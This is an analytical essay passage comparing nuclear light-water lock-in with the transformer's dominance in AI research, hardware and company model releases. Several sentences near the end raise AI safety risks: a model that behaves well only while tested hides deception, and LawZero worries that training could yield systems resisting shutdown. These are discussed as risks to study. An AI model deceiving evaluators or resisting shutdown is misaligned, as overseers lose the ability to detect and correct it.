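Light water's suppliers, operators and regulators all learned their work on light water, and many AI programmers and researchers have similarly learned theirs on neural networks. Fishman and Hancox-Li point to the time programmers have put into TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two best-known software libraries for building neural networks, and to the intuitions researchers have developed about how to train such networks well. Someone developing a different kind of system has to write more of the software, has fewer published results to borrow from and can expect less attention. Each year of work on the leading method makes the next year's work on it easier or, in the terms of Cowan's bandit model, pulling the familiar arm also raises its payoff.

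Chips have followed the same course. Hooker estimated that a new chip takes $30 million to $80 million and two to three years to develop. Chip makers recover that investment only if customers want the same kind of computation for more than three years, so they optimize for models that already sell. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), AI's demand for computation is now the main driver of GPU progress. Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that do small matrix multiplications directly, and support for 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 32-bit ones. Intel and AMD then built similar units.

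AI companies have therefore replaced video-game players in funding chip development, and they now pay for chips that suit their own models. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which a type of model that trains efficiently attracts more benchmarks, better tools and more investment, until its dominance looks inevitable. The essay adds that the loop does not make the transformer scientifically empty or prove that any alternative was better.

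*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the industry could commit further to transformers because the hardware suits them, and neglect text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and refines it in several steps instead of writing one word at a time. Text diffusion is a poor example of an architecture being shut out, because it is a different way of generating text, and many text diffusion models use a transformer to do the refining. It can also run on much of the same hardware.

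Serving software, which runs a trained model for many users at once, is more closely tied to attention. A transformer stores the keys and values of the words it has already processed to avoid recomputing them, and this store grows with every word. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the default setup for long passages as a GPU with as much fast memory as possible and software that manages the store in small pages. A model that keeps a running summary of fixed size has no growing store to manage, so it would gain little from that engineering.

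Chips are less specialized than this might suggest. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) notes that Google's TPUs specialized in multiplying large, full grids of numbers and did not commit to any particular model. It argues that building a single mechanism into a chip is worthwhile only while that mechanism remains a large and stable part of the useful work. Software changes quickly enough to make narrower designs risky. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* finds no single winning chip. It lists GPUs as the default for training the largest models, Google's and Amazon's chips as credible alternatives, and designs from Groq and Cerebras among the defaults when users need very fast answers. Some efforts have failed, including Dojo, a custom system that Tesla wound down in 2025.

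A variety of chips does not guarantee a variety of models, because their makers all compete to run the same language models. Dependence on one supplier is also a separate problem from dependence on one design. *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* (2026) calls the dominance of Nvidia's software a single point of failure for the world's computing and proposes a common set of instructions for GPUs from different makers. Common instructions might weaken Nvidia's position, but they would make the existing kind of computation easier to run everywhere.

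The best test of whether tools have frozen the transformer is what developers have released. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 59 releases from 14 families of models, up to 22 September 2026, and finds that attention designs have become more varied. Some models attend to only a selection of earlier words when processing each word. Others compress all the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, which saves memory but makes it impossible to look up a particular earlier word. A growing number use different methods in different layers.

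Tan and colleagues also compared 11 of the strongest models whose parameters are public, and found that looking up individual earlier words plays a persistent role in them. So developers have changed a lot around attention without giving it up. The catalogue is selective and excludes designs that companies keep secret, so it is weak evidence about the most advanced private models. But it is hard to reconcile with strict lock-in, in which nobody has a reason to try anything else. Light water also kept changing after it won, but its engineers did not start adding parts from gas-cooled reactors.

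In image recognition, however, transformers took over many tasks from convolutional networks, and Fishman and Hancox-Li report that some of this success came from engineering improvements unrelated to attention. When researchers added those improvements to an older convolutional design, it became competitive with transformers on large sets of images. The older design had looked worse partly because people had stopped improving it. Similarly, Canada's heavy-water reactors became reliable after American utilities had given up on the type.

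Accumulated experience is a strong force in AI, probably the strongest of those that helped light water. It protects neural networks and matrix multiplication from being replaced much more than it protects any particular version of the transformer.

### Has AI research narrowed?

The Atomic Energy Commission tried most of the alternatives to light water once at full scale and then stopped paying for them. Researchers can test for a similar loss of variety in AI by counting the topics that papers cover. Klinger and colleagues did this with arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. From the 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020, they picked out those about AI by category and vocabulary. They then used a computer program to sort the words in the abstracts into topics, and had more than 500 left after removing the uninformative ones.

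They measured diversity in three ways. The first measure is based on how evenly the papers are spread over the topics, so ten topics with a tenth of the papers each count as more diverse than ten topics of which one has nearly all the papers. The second also includes how different the topics are from one another, and the third uses only those differences and ignores the number of papers. The first two measures rose strongly after 2012 but did not grow further from 2017. The third rose earlier and more smoothly before it levelled off.

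Two studies from November 2026 use other collections of papers. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) measures how unequally papers from 41 conferences and 139 journals were divided among 150 topics. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the full text of papers in pairs. A pair scores 0 if both papers use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they have no words in common, so a falling average means that papers are becoming more alike.

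| Study | Papers | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klinger and colleagues | AI papers on arXiv | Up to August 2020 | Diversity rose after 2012 and stagnated from 2017 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 494,311 AI papers from conferences and journals | 1990–2021 | Inequality between topics fell until about 2012, then rose |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | 2.5 million papers in five fields, including computer science | 2015–2025 | Computer-science papers grew steadily more alike; mathematics and physics did not change |

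The first two studies differ on the years just after 2012, when deep learning took off. Klinger and colleagues found growing variety, while Zhou and colleagues found growing concentration. The difference may come from the collections of papers they used. Of the AI papers that Klinger and colleagues found on arXiv, 94% date from after 2012, so part of the early rise in variety could come from whole groups of researchers starting to post there. Conference and journal papers give a steadier picture of that period. Both studies found that variety was no longer growing by the late 2010s.

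Bekkerman and colleagues have data up to 2025, but for computer science as a whole. They attribute the growing similarity to researchers gathering around deep learning and generative AI. Similarity could have grown because people in databases or security took up neural networks, even if AI specialists were as varied as before. Layout could also account for part of the increase. The share of computer-science papers that followed a standard seven-section order rose from 1% to 19%, and in medicine and biology, standard publishing phrases accounted for most of an apparent loss of variety. The trend was already under way in 2015 and has slowed slightly since 2021, so chatbots did not start it.

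Counts of particular subjects show a more abrupt change. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 5 papers on large language models in 2022 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and 447 in 2025. But researchers can use large language models to study almost anything, so another shift may be more telling. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) finds that between 2020 and 2025 research moved away from improving model architecture and towards perception, reasoning and interaction, as tends to happen when people regard the basic design as settled.

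Companies seem to have contributed to the narrowing, though the evidence is mixed. Klinger and colleagues drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers and found that those with an author employed by a company were less diverse on every measure. They also compared 188 organizations, adjusting for how much each one published. Companies were usually less diverse, but the difference was statistically significant in only 5 of the 18 versions of the analysis. Some of the least diverse organizations were universities that work closely with companies, including MIT and Stanford.

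Companies accounted for only about a tenth of participations in AI research, counting one for each organization involved in a paper. The 15 most active companies nevertheless took part in about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019. Still, companies could narrow the field much only by influencing what everyone else works on. Papers involving a company received 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for the others. The ratio was still about two to one after Klinger and colleagues allowed for topic, year and number of collaborators. This fits the idea that academics follow companies' lead, but companies also hire strong researchers, whose papers might be cited as often if they worked elsewhere. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) cites a similar finding by Liang and others, that industry research has more impact and university research is more unconventional.

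Benchmarks also push researchers towards the leading method. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), drawing on Koch and Peterson, lists several approaches that faded quickly after about 2014, including Bayesian networks, which explicitly represent how one event makes another more or less likely. More computation reliably improved deep learning's scores but not those of the other methods. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) describes this as a loop in which benchmarks and the models that do well on them reinforce each other.

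Concentration has benefits as well. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe two waves of unification, one around deep learning in about 2015 and a later one around the transformer. Specialists in images can now read papers about language and borrow their techniques without separate training. But a field with one method loses an independent check on its answers. A biologist can put more trust in a protein-folding prediction made by both a transformer and a quite different statistical method than in one made by two transformers, which may share the same fault.

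Klinger and colleagues concede that some of the earlier variety may have been useless, because researchers may have kept to older methods out of habit or lacked the computers for newer ones. Zhou and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that concentration is permanent. AI research was more concentrated in 1990 than in 2012, and its leading topic in the early 1990s, a simple neural network called the multilayer perceptron, gradually lost that position. Far less money depended on it, though, than depends on today's leading topics.

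Safety research can narrow in the same way. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind bases its safety plans on the assumption that the current approach to AI will continue. It says this approach has a "first mover advantage" in expertise and capital, and expects its continued progress to reduce the incentive to invest in alternatives. If a different approach replaced it, many of the safety plans would no longer be appropriate. American reactor rules were similarly ill-suited to other designs, because regulators wrote them with light water in mind. But DeepMind defines the current approach broadly, as learning and search with growing amounts of computation and data, so a successor to the transformer could easily fit it.

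### Buying before the results are in

American utilities ordered about 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity before full-scale plants of both light-water types were running. AI companies also commit early. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes firms that reserve scarce computing capacity years in advance. Access to computing lets them build better models, which attract customers, whose payments finance more equipment. Outside researchers can study smaller models but may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about its largest one.

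Much larger training runs are planned. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites estimates that the computation in the largest runs has grown about fourfold each year, and that a run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much as GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. An increase of that size takes between six and seven years at fourfold growth. The 2030 run might need the equivalent of 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and a site that draws between one and five gigawatts, the output of one to five large reactors. It would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

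In 1968 the average reactor on order was less than five times the size of the largest proven one, so one year of AI growth is nearly as big a step as the one that got American utilities into trouble. But AI companies find out sooner whether a larger scale works. Oyster Creek took about six years from announcement to commercial operation, and dozens of utilities ordered plants before it was running. An AI company can train a model, see how much better it is and then decide on the next one. In its plan, DeepMind likewise expects developers to keep spending only if each intermediate model shows that more computation still brings gains.

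Data centres are harder to reconsider than models, because companies have to order them before they know what they will run there. But buying GPUs commits a company to matrix multiplication, and the hybrid designs that Tan and colleagues describe can use the same chips. A company that has built too much capacity for transformers will want to fill it, and a more efficient neural network could use it, though capsule or spiking networks would not suit the chips. Early buying therefore strongly entrenches accelerators and the practice of scaling, but entrenches the transformer only indirectly.

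Selling below cost could add to this. General Electric and Westinghouse sold their turnkey plants at a loss, which smaller reactor makers could not afford to match. Suppose an established AI company spends $10 to answer a batch of questions and charges $6 to win customers, while a newcomer with a better design spends $8. If the newcomer matches the price, it loses $2 on every batch, and it needs investors who will cover that loss until the established company raises its price. However, AI customers are much less committed than the utilities, which expected to run their turnkey plants for decades. A business that rents access to a model can usually change suppliers by rewriting some software, and may not know which architecture it is renting.

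Low prices would therefore protect today's companies more than today's architecture. Those companies have the most to gain from a cheaper architecture, because they pay for the computation, and they are free to adopt one. General Electric was less free to switch designs once it had light-water factories and utilities waiting for light-water plants.

### Competition between countries

The Soviet thermonuclear test of 1953 made the US government more impatient for a civilian power station, which favoured the design that was furthest along. Klinger and colleagues think that talk of a global AI race has a similar effect. Governments want technology that will soon strengthen their own industries, whereas the benefits of investing in a variety of technologies may come much later and may go to another country.

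In a model by the economists Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus, competing firms pursue whatever pays soonest. Countries could reason the same way. Suppose one AI design would be worth 10 to a country next year, and a slower one would be worth 30 in five years. If the country thinks it has only a one-in-five chance of still being in the race by then, the slower design is worth 6 to it, so it chooses the quick one. Its rival does the same, and both end up with 10, although each would have preferred to wait for the 30 if it had trusted the other to wait too.

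This explains haste better than the choice of a design. In 1953 the Commission had one reactor type ready to build and several that would take longer. A government that wants better AI quickly has less reason to favour the transformer over a hybrid, because companies can build either now. But it has a strong reason to pass over approaches that are still mostly proposals, such as Bengio's Scientist AI.

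Rivalry can also produce variety. Britain, France and Canada chose reactors that ran on natural uranium partly to avoid depending on American enrichment. *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* reports that export controls on advanced chips have similarly made a national supply of computing power a priority for several countries. A country that can't buy enough of the best chips has a reason to build its own and to look for models that need less computation. Hooker notes that in 2018 China announced a $47 billion semiconductor fund and the American military research agency DARPA committed $1.5 billion to microelectronics, but doubts that sums of this size are enough for chips made from new materials, which can take 10 to 20 years to develop.

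National research programmes also differ. Zhou and colleagues found that the United States was strong in language processing and robotics, China in computer vision, and Japan mostly in robotics. Countries tended to move into topics close to those they already knew. This is a kind of path dependence, but it leads countries in different directions. Competition between states plausibly explains the speed of AI development, but it is a weak explanation for why the transformer became dominant.

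### No counterpart to the Navy

The Navy picked light water and paid for the work that gave manufacturers their experience with it. No military customer picked the transformer, and other laboratories chose to adopt it after testing it on their own problems.

Governments backed particular AI designs in the 1980s. Hooker describes Japan's Fifth Generation project and the Connection Machine, an unusual parallel computer whose maker had money from DARPA. Both favoured logic programming, which suited expert systems and other rule-based AI. Rule-based AI had been the mainstream since the 1960s, and students of AI were expected to learn its programming languages, LISP and Prolog. The maker of the Connection Machine went bankrupt after the initial funding ran out. Neural networks overtook the rule-based approach about two decades later.

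This history is nearly the reverse of the reactor story. The approach with state sponsors, established tools and most of the researchers lost to one that had struggled for decades. Early backing did not lock AI into the favoured approach, perhaps because the backers gave up too soon and few customers had bought anything. DARPA never had a fleet that depended on the Connection Machine, whereas the Navy had 46 nuclear ships launched or under construction by the end of 1960.

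Large technology companies now come closest to playing the Navy's role. Klinger and colleagues found that company research concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems and using GPUs more efficiently, while universities did relatively more on medical scans, healthcare, law and ethics. Advertising produces a lot of data, and showing the wrong advert does little harm. A hospital may have few records of a rare disease and need to know why a system recommends a treatment. A method that suits advertising may therefore suit medicine badly, just as the compactness that mattered a great deal in a submarine mattered very little in a power station on land.

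However, the companies' needs overlap with everyone else's far more than the Navy's did. They sell general assistants to hospitals, schools and each other, and they lose business if a competitor's product works better. Rickover was building reactors for a fleet that would never have to sell electricity. AI companies have least reason to meet the needs of people who don't pay them, including anyone harmed by a system that somebody else bought. The people who lived near the first large reactors were in the same position.

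## Where does the comparison break down?

Light-water reactors kept their market partly because switching to another type took years. A utility that wanted a different reactor had to wait for one to be built, and engineers could not learn whether a new design worked until it was running. AI developers can change designs far more quickly. In 2025 and 2026, two Chinese companies released large models with alternatives to standard attention, and one of them had gone back to standard attention only months earlier.

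### The price of a trial

Oyster Creek, the first turnkey plant, ran from 1969 to 2018. American reactor licences initially last 40 years, and regulators have extended many of them by 20. A utility that chose badly in 1965 could still have the same reactor decades later. By contrast, the AI company MiniMax released its M2 model in October 2025 and had released M3 by June 2026. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu et al., 2026) describes the form of attention that M3 uses.

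Trying a new reactor was slow and expensive. Shippingport took four and a half years to go from the commissioners' decision to full power, and its nuclear part alone cost about $55 million in 1950s money. A new form of attention can be tested by changing the attention in a partly trained AI model and training it further. MiniMax's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), describes tests of this kind that ran for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). M2's full training took 29.2 trillion tokens, so a test of one trillion uses about 3% as many.

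Training M2 on a trillion tokens as a test would cost roughly $110,000. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. M2 has 230 billion parameters but uses only 9.8 billion of them for any one token, so a trillion tokens need about 6 × 10²² operations. At 300 trillion operations a second, that takes about 54,000 chip-hours, or a little over two days on a thousand chips, at $2 per chip-hour. MiniMax's real bill was surely higher, because the engineers tried many versions and long passages need extra computation. Even a hundred times this estimate is a fifth of what Shippingport's reactor cost, before allowing for inflation.

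Testing a new architecture costs more as models grow. If fully training a leading model costs $1 billion, a test at 3% of that scale costs $30 million, and the company then has to risk the full $1 billion on the result. Companies that train such models mostly keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't tell how often they take that risk.

### MiniMax's two reversals

MiniMax had already moved away from standard attention once, in its 2025 model Text-01. Some layers used standard attention, and others used a kind that needs less computation and keeps a running summary of the text. Small versions did as well as standard attention on the usual tests of knowledge, mathematics and long documents. At a larger scale, the design was clearly worse at questions that need several linked steps of reasoning. Sun, who led the first stage of M2's training, explained this in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full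 Attention Model?* in late October 2025. The team used standard attention in every layer of M2.

For M2, the team had also tested a sliding window, in which some layers look only at recent words. The scores in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* show how easily a developer could have missed the problem.

| Test | Standard attention | With sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding the commonest words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
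| Finding the commonest words in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Fixing software bugs, after further training | 54.7 | 50.2 |

Sun's explanation describes a small case of path dependence inside a single model. The parts of the network that search the whole text for a matching passage formed early in training, when every layer could still see all of it. After the engineers narrowed the view, further training hardly changed those parts. The team could have left them alone if it had known where they all were, but Sun thought finding every one was nearly impossible.

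The software was a second obstacle. Chips spent much of their time waiting for memory when they ran the more efficient kinds of attention. Engineers also had to work out how to reuse stored results across requests that begin with the same text, which saves a lot of money with standard attention. Sodium-cooled reactors had a similar problem because almost every part, including pumps and steam generators, needed a new version. But Sun thought the software problems were all solvable, and a programming team can solve them without building a factory.

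MiniMax's verdict affected other developers. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025), a researcher whose team was betting on mixed designs, wrote that the first instinct on hearing that a major lab had tried this approach and failed is to listen. Within days, many people online had concluded that attention methods that use less compute had no future, which tscholak thought was a misreading. American utilities similarly took other utilities' orders as evidence about light water.

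Then MiniMax changed course again. In the design that Lai and colleagues describe, a small extra component scores every earlier token for relevance. It groups the tokens into blocks of 128 and picks the best 16 blocks, always including the most recent one. The main attention step then runs as usual on only those 2,048 tokens. At the end of a million-token passage, this replaces a million full comparisons with about two thousand. The total saving is smaller, about 28-fold at that length, because the extra component still scores every earlier token. On an Nvidia chip, the model read a million-token input about 14 times as fast as before and wrote its output nearly 8 times as fast.

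MiniMax tested this on a model with 109 billion parameters. It trained one version with standard attention for 3 trillion tokens and another with the new design from the start. A third version used standard attention for 2.6 trillion tokens and the new design for the last 400 billion, or 13% of the total. All three scored about the same on most tests. The third version was slightly behind on some, including mathematics and programming, and after extra training on long passages it nearly matched the standard-attention version on 128,000-token tests. MiniMax ran the tests itself, and Lai and colleagues concede that the design still lags in finding information in long texts.

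Converting to the sliding window failed and converting to the new design succeeded, probably because the new design still lets the model relate any word to any earlier one. The new design is closely related to standard attention, and its developers chose it partly to keep using existing software and chips.

This history differs from Cowan's multi-armed bandit, in which a government abandons a sound design after one unlucky trial. In the earlier example, every trial used up a whole year's order. Suppose the government can instead test the new design on a tenth of the order and get the old design's payoff of 4 from the rest. It would then be worth testing the new design up to four times before dropping it. If a sound design fails half its trials, these smaller trials would reduce the chance of wrongly dropping it from 50% to about 6%.

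### Moonshot's step from trial to product

In the same week as Sun's explanation, researchers at another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, reported the opposite result. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) described a model in which most attention layers keep a fixed-size memory and selectively overwrite parts of it as they process text. The researchers claimed that this was the first such design to beat standard attention in fair comparisons on both short and long texts. The model needed up to 75% less memory for the store of earlier words, as one would expect if three layers in four stopped keeping that store.

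The trial model had 48 billion parameters and used 3 billion of them for each token. On 16 July 2026, about eight and a half months after the trial, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a commercial model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 58 times as many. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) confirms that the model uses the new attention in three of every four attention layers.

A company that puts a new design into its largest model has accepted the risk of being wrong, so K3 is better evidence than the trial was. The attention mechanism's contribution is harder to determine. SemiAnalysis relays Moonshot's claim that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much improvement from its computation as its predecessor, K2, but Moonshot also changed how K3's layers pass information to one another and how the model selects which parameters to use. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest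 Open-Source LLM* (2026) puts K3 close to the leading closed models, but the government is likely to be generous to a local company.

We also know about Moonshot's and MiniMax's cases because the companies published their work. A developer that tried another design and dropped it might never publish, so these cases probably make switching look easier than it is.

### Can a small trial predict a large model?

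Britain scaled up its advanced gas-cooled reactor almost 19-fold from one prototype. The designers had to enlarge everything at once, and Britain spent years repairing the result. Moonshot's 58-fold scale-up was less reckless than it looks. Moonshot had already built some of the largest open models, so mainly the new components were untested at that scale.

AI developers also have scaling laws, a tool that reactor designers lacked. These formulas, fitted to many small training runs, relate a model's prediction error to the computation used to train it. Suppose a standard design has an avoidable error of 1.00 in a small run, and each doubling of computation cuts it by 10%. A new design starts at 1.05, but each doubling cuts its error by 12%. After two doublings, the new design has almost caught up, with both at about 0.81. After ten more, if the pattern holds, the standard design would be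 at about 0.28 and the new one at about 0.23. A developer could therefore choose the new design based on small runs in which it was never ahead.

Utilities also relied on a scaling rule that bigger plants are cheaper per kilowatt. The rule failed because it left out the longer time needed to build them. Scaling laws for language models have a similar weakness. They predict average error over ordinary text, and MiniMax's experience shows that a model can do well on average while losing a particular ability. Sun added that the outcome can depend on the mixture of training data, so an experiment from last month may have a different result if repeated today.

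Equipment is much easier to reuse when an AI architecture changes than when a reactor design does. A utility that replaced a light-water core with a sodium one could have kept at most its turbine hall. Lai and colleagues ran both kinds of attention on the same Nvidia chips, although they had to write new software, including a routine for choosing the best blocks that was up to five times as fast as the standard library's.

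Engineers can change a model's attention mechanism even after training it, but they could not convert a light-water reactor such as Oyster Creek into a gas-cooled reactor in a comparable way. Tan and colleagues describe several methods for converting a trained model. In one, engineers first replace standard attention with a form that needs less computation and train the new version to imitate the original. They then restore standard attention one layer at a time, each time choosing the layer that most reduces the difference between the two models, and continue the imitation training after each choice.

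| | Reactors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Service life | Oyster Creek ran for almost 49 years | MiniMax released M2 and M3 about eight months apart |
| First trial | Shippingport took four and a half years | A trillion-token test at M2's size takes about two days on a thousand chips |
| Step from trial to product | Almost 19 times (Britain) | 58 times (Moonshot) |
| What the owner keeps | Perhaps the turbines and generators | The chips, most of the data and sometimes the trained model |

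These cases all involve changes within one family of designs, neural networks that multiply large grids of numbers and are trained in much the same way. They provide little evidence about the cost of leaving that family. Scientist AI could use the same chips, but it would need training data in a different form, and nobody could test the design in advance by giving an existing chatbot a few days of extra training.

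### An open contest

Utilities committed to light-water reactors before full-scale results existed, whereas AI laboratories could test the transformer on their own problems first. Researchers have kept challenging it since, and Moonshot replaced most of its attention with a rival mechanism after a side-by-side test. Such testing makes an avoidable mistake about performance less likely in AI than it was in nuclear power.

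The contests ran on GPUs, however, so a design that suited GPUs badly, such as the capsule network, could hardly compete at scale. Using the same training recipe for every design can also favour the established one, because designs respond differently to training methods and researchers have spent years tuning the usual methods for transformers. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of attention using an identical recipe, and theirs still won, but another new design could lose under the standard recipe and win under one tuned for it.

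The scoring mostly left out safety. Lai and colleagues list results on 34 representative tests, including mathematics, programming, and understanding images and video, but none measures whether a model deceives people or how easily a person can follow its reasoning. This is reasonable in a paper about the first stage of training, because developers do most of their safety work later. But a new architecture could match the old one on all 34 tests while doing more of its reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read, and the company would see only a cheaper model with equal scores.

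The reactor market had the same gap, because the price of electricity did not include the full cost of an accident. Utilities would have learned more about costs from open contests, but the contests would not have solved this problem unless somebody had also scored the designs on safety.

### Ways in which AI could lock in harder

Cheap trials help only if people discover a flaw while they still have time to act on it. In some respects, AI is in a worse position than nuclear power.

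**AI deployment is much faster.** Oyster Creek took about six years to go from announcement to commercial operation. Moonshot put K3 on its website and into its programming tools on the day it announced the model, and planned to publish the parameters by 27 July, eleven days later. A regulator can order a utility to shut down a reactor at a known site, but a developer can't take back a model's parameters once outsiders have downloaded them.

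**Copies of a model share its flaws.** Two reactors of one design still differ in their welds, operators and repairs, while every copy of a model has the same parameters. Suppose 100 separately developed systems each have an independent 1% chance of some dangerous fault. On average one of them has it, and the chance that all 100 do is practically zero. If the 100 systems are copies of one model, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all of them have the fault. An attacker who finds it in one copy can use it against all the others.

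Copying also makes AI systems easier to repair than reactors. After Three Mile Island, American regulators required changes at one plant after another. An AI company can update every copy it runs itself, but not copies that other people have downloaded.

A flaw could also pass from one model to its successors, as one of the lasting imprints Jedlička describes. Converting an old model takes little training because it keeps most of what the model has learned, including anything harmful that nobody has noticed. Sun found that later training barely changed some behavior learned early, which suggests that this could happen, but the finding concerned the ability to search a text, not safety.

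**AI systems can speed up work on the existing design.** MiniMax says that M2.7, an update of M2, investigates failed training runs without help and edits the software through which it works. This saves time in work on models like M2.7. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) gives a general reason to worry about such savings, which is that people give up more by leaving an established approach if AI mainly makes that approach more productive. Suppose a year's work would produce 10 improvements to a standard design or 12 to a rival. If AI tools triple productivity on the standard design but only double it on the rival, the totals become 30 and 24, so a laboratory that would have chosen the rival now has a reason to stay with the standard design.

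Mabrok, writing about science as a whole, also gives reasons for optimism. An AI system might connect abandoned ideas in published research with current problems. It has no career to protect or years of training in one method to defend. This argument is persuasive about individual habits but less so about incentives, because a company decides what its AI researchers work on. If it rewards them for higher scores next month, they will probably favour whatever raises those scores, as human researchers would.

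AI could also make switching easier. Alternatives to standard attention were held back in large part by missing software, which AI systems already write well. Whether AI helps the established design more than its rivals depends partly on what people ask it to do. The effect is plausible, but these sources don't measure it.

**Harm could occur before a developer switches designs.** A developer that can replace a design in eight months still exposes people to it for that long, plus the time it takes to notice the problem. If a hidden flaw takes two years to find, halving the switching time from eight months to four cuts the total exposure only from 32 months to 28. Sun wrote that discovering the real problems is often far harder than solving them, and gave the example of an earlier MiniMax model, M1, which had serious trouble with numerical precision during reinforcement learning. Deception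 could be even harder to find, because the system might behave well whenever people tested it.

A reactor also can't resist its own replacement, although companies and workers that depended on power stations did defend them. LawZero worries that the usual training could produce AI systems that resist being shut down. A capable system with that tendency would add a barrier to replacement that utilities never faced.

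### What one case can prove

Even if all of Cowan's history is correct, it may be weak evidence about AI, because people study light water because it is a well-known case of lock-in. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that early government backing locks in the favoured design in 80% of cases or in 20%. If they pick a case at random and it ended in lock-in, the probability of the 80% view rises from 50% to 80%. But if they search for a case of lock-in, they would find one under either view, so finding it leaves the probability at 50%.

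Reactor history also includes an early leader that lost. Britain's gas-graphite reactors were supplying the national grid more than a year before Shippingport reached full power. Someone applying Arthur's model to civilian power stations in 1957 could reasonably have predicted that gas-graphite reactors would win. The model favours light water if naval reactors count as earlier adoptions, but it is much easier to know which adoptions to count after the market has settled.

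Rule-based AI lost its lead despite government sponsorship. The transformer's present dominance therefore doesn't show whether it will keep its lead, as the light-water reactor did, or lose it, as rule-based AI did.

Jedlička uses historical analogies to find patterns worth looking for, without claiming that AI will repeat any of them. The same limit makes sense for light water. One case can refute a universal claim, such as that careful buyers always wait for full-scale results before committing. It can also show that a mechanism is possible, but people still have to look for it and measure it in AI. One such mechanism is that a failed trial ends interest in an alternative. MiniMax's second change is direct evidence against it, since the company remained interested in attention methods that use less compute even after its own trial of one failed.

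There is no comparable evidence about whether developers would abandon a design because it is dangerous. MiniMax and Moonshot changed their designs to save computation, which also saved them money. When American utilities lost confidence in light-water reactors, they cancelled new orders and kept running most of the plants they already had, rather than switching to a safer reactor.

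## What could keep other AI designs available, and at what cost?

By 1980 American utilities knew far more about large light-water reactors than they had in 1966, but they had already built the plants, so changing them was much harder. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem that year. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify the change. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that harmful effects show up only after people have deployed a technology, scaled it up and built other things around it.

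Paul David, the economic historian who made the QWERTY keyboard a famous example of path dependence, called governments choosing between competing designs "blind giants" because a small push can decide which design wins early on, when officials know least about the designs. In Arthur's model, a few early orders can shift the odds, but a modest subsidy achieves nothing once one design is far ahead.

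David also disagreed with Liebowitz and Margolis about which losses matter. Suppose a poor choice costs society 60, undoing it would cost 80, and avoiding it at the start would have cost 10. Undoing it now would not be worthwhile, but society is still 50 worse off than if it had avoided the choice. Considering only whether switching is worthwhile today misses that loss, which a government deciding about the next technology would want to know about.

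But early control may not be as easy as the dilemma implies. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* questions three assumptions behind the dilemma, about timing, knowledge and power. Reactor history gives some reason to doubt the assumption about power. Hafstad tried to compare designs in 1953, before any American utility had built a reactor, and the commissioners overruled him.

### What Collingridge recommended

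Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply, since he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. When the cost of correction was unknown, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them would lose less money. He also wanted several options kept open, and accepted that many small units would give up some of the savings of a few large ones.

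His warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialized infrastructure. Nuclear power has all four. In a 1983 book about nuclear policy in Britain, the United States and France, he argued that these features made mistakes very expensive to reverse. He concluded that governments should not develop such technologies, and that research on breeder reactors should stop because breeders were even less flexible than ordinary reactors.

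That conclusion is hard to reconcile with his advice to keep options open. The sodium-cooled breeder was light water's best-funded rival, so ending research on it would have made nuclear power less varied. Collingridge could answer that the options worth keeping were other ways of supplying or saving energy, but this leaves open whether variety should be judged among reactors or across energy options as a whole. Someone who wants variety in AI likewise has to decide whether it means several kinds of attention, several training methods, or alternatives to neural networks.

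By Collingridge's signs, an AI model is fairly flexible, since MiniMax replaced one within eight months, but a data centre that draws several gigawatts is not, because it takes years to plan, costs billions of dollars and needs its own power supply. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle", in which planners build extra capacity in case demand grows, and consumers then use more because the supply is there. AI companies that build data centres ahead of demand have a similar reason to find uses for them, and each new use seems to confirm the forecast of demand.

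Warning decision-makers that a technology is inflexible may not deter them, because the features that make it inflexible can benefit them. Large reactors needed experts and central control, which suited the governments that wanted them. Similarly, the owner of a data centre benefits when few competitors can afford one. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could get real influence over it.

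### Why researchers neglect the alternatives

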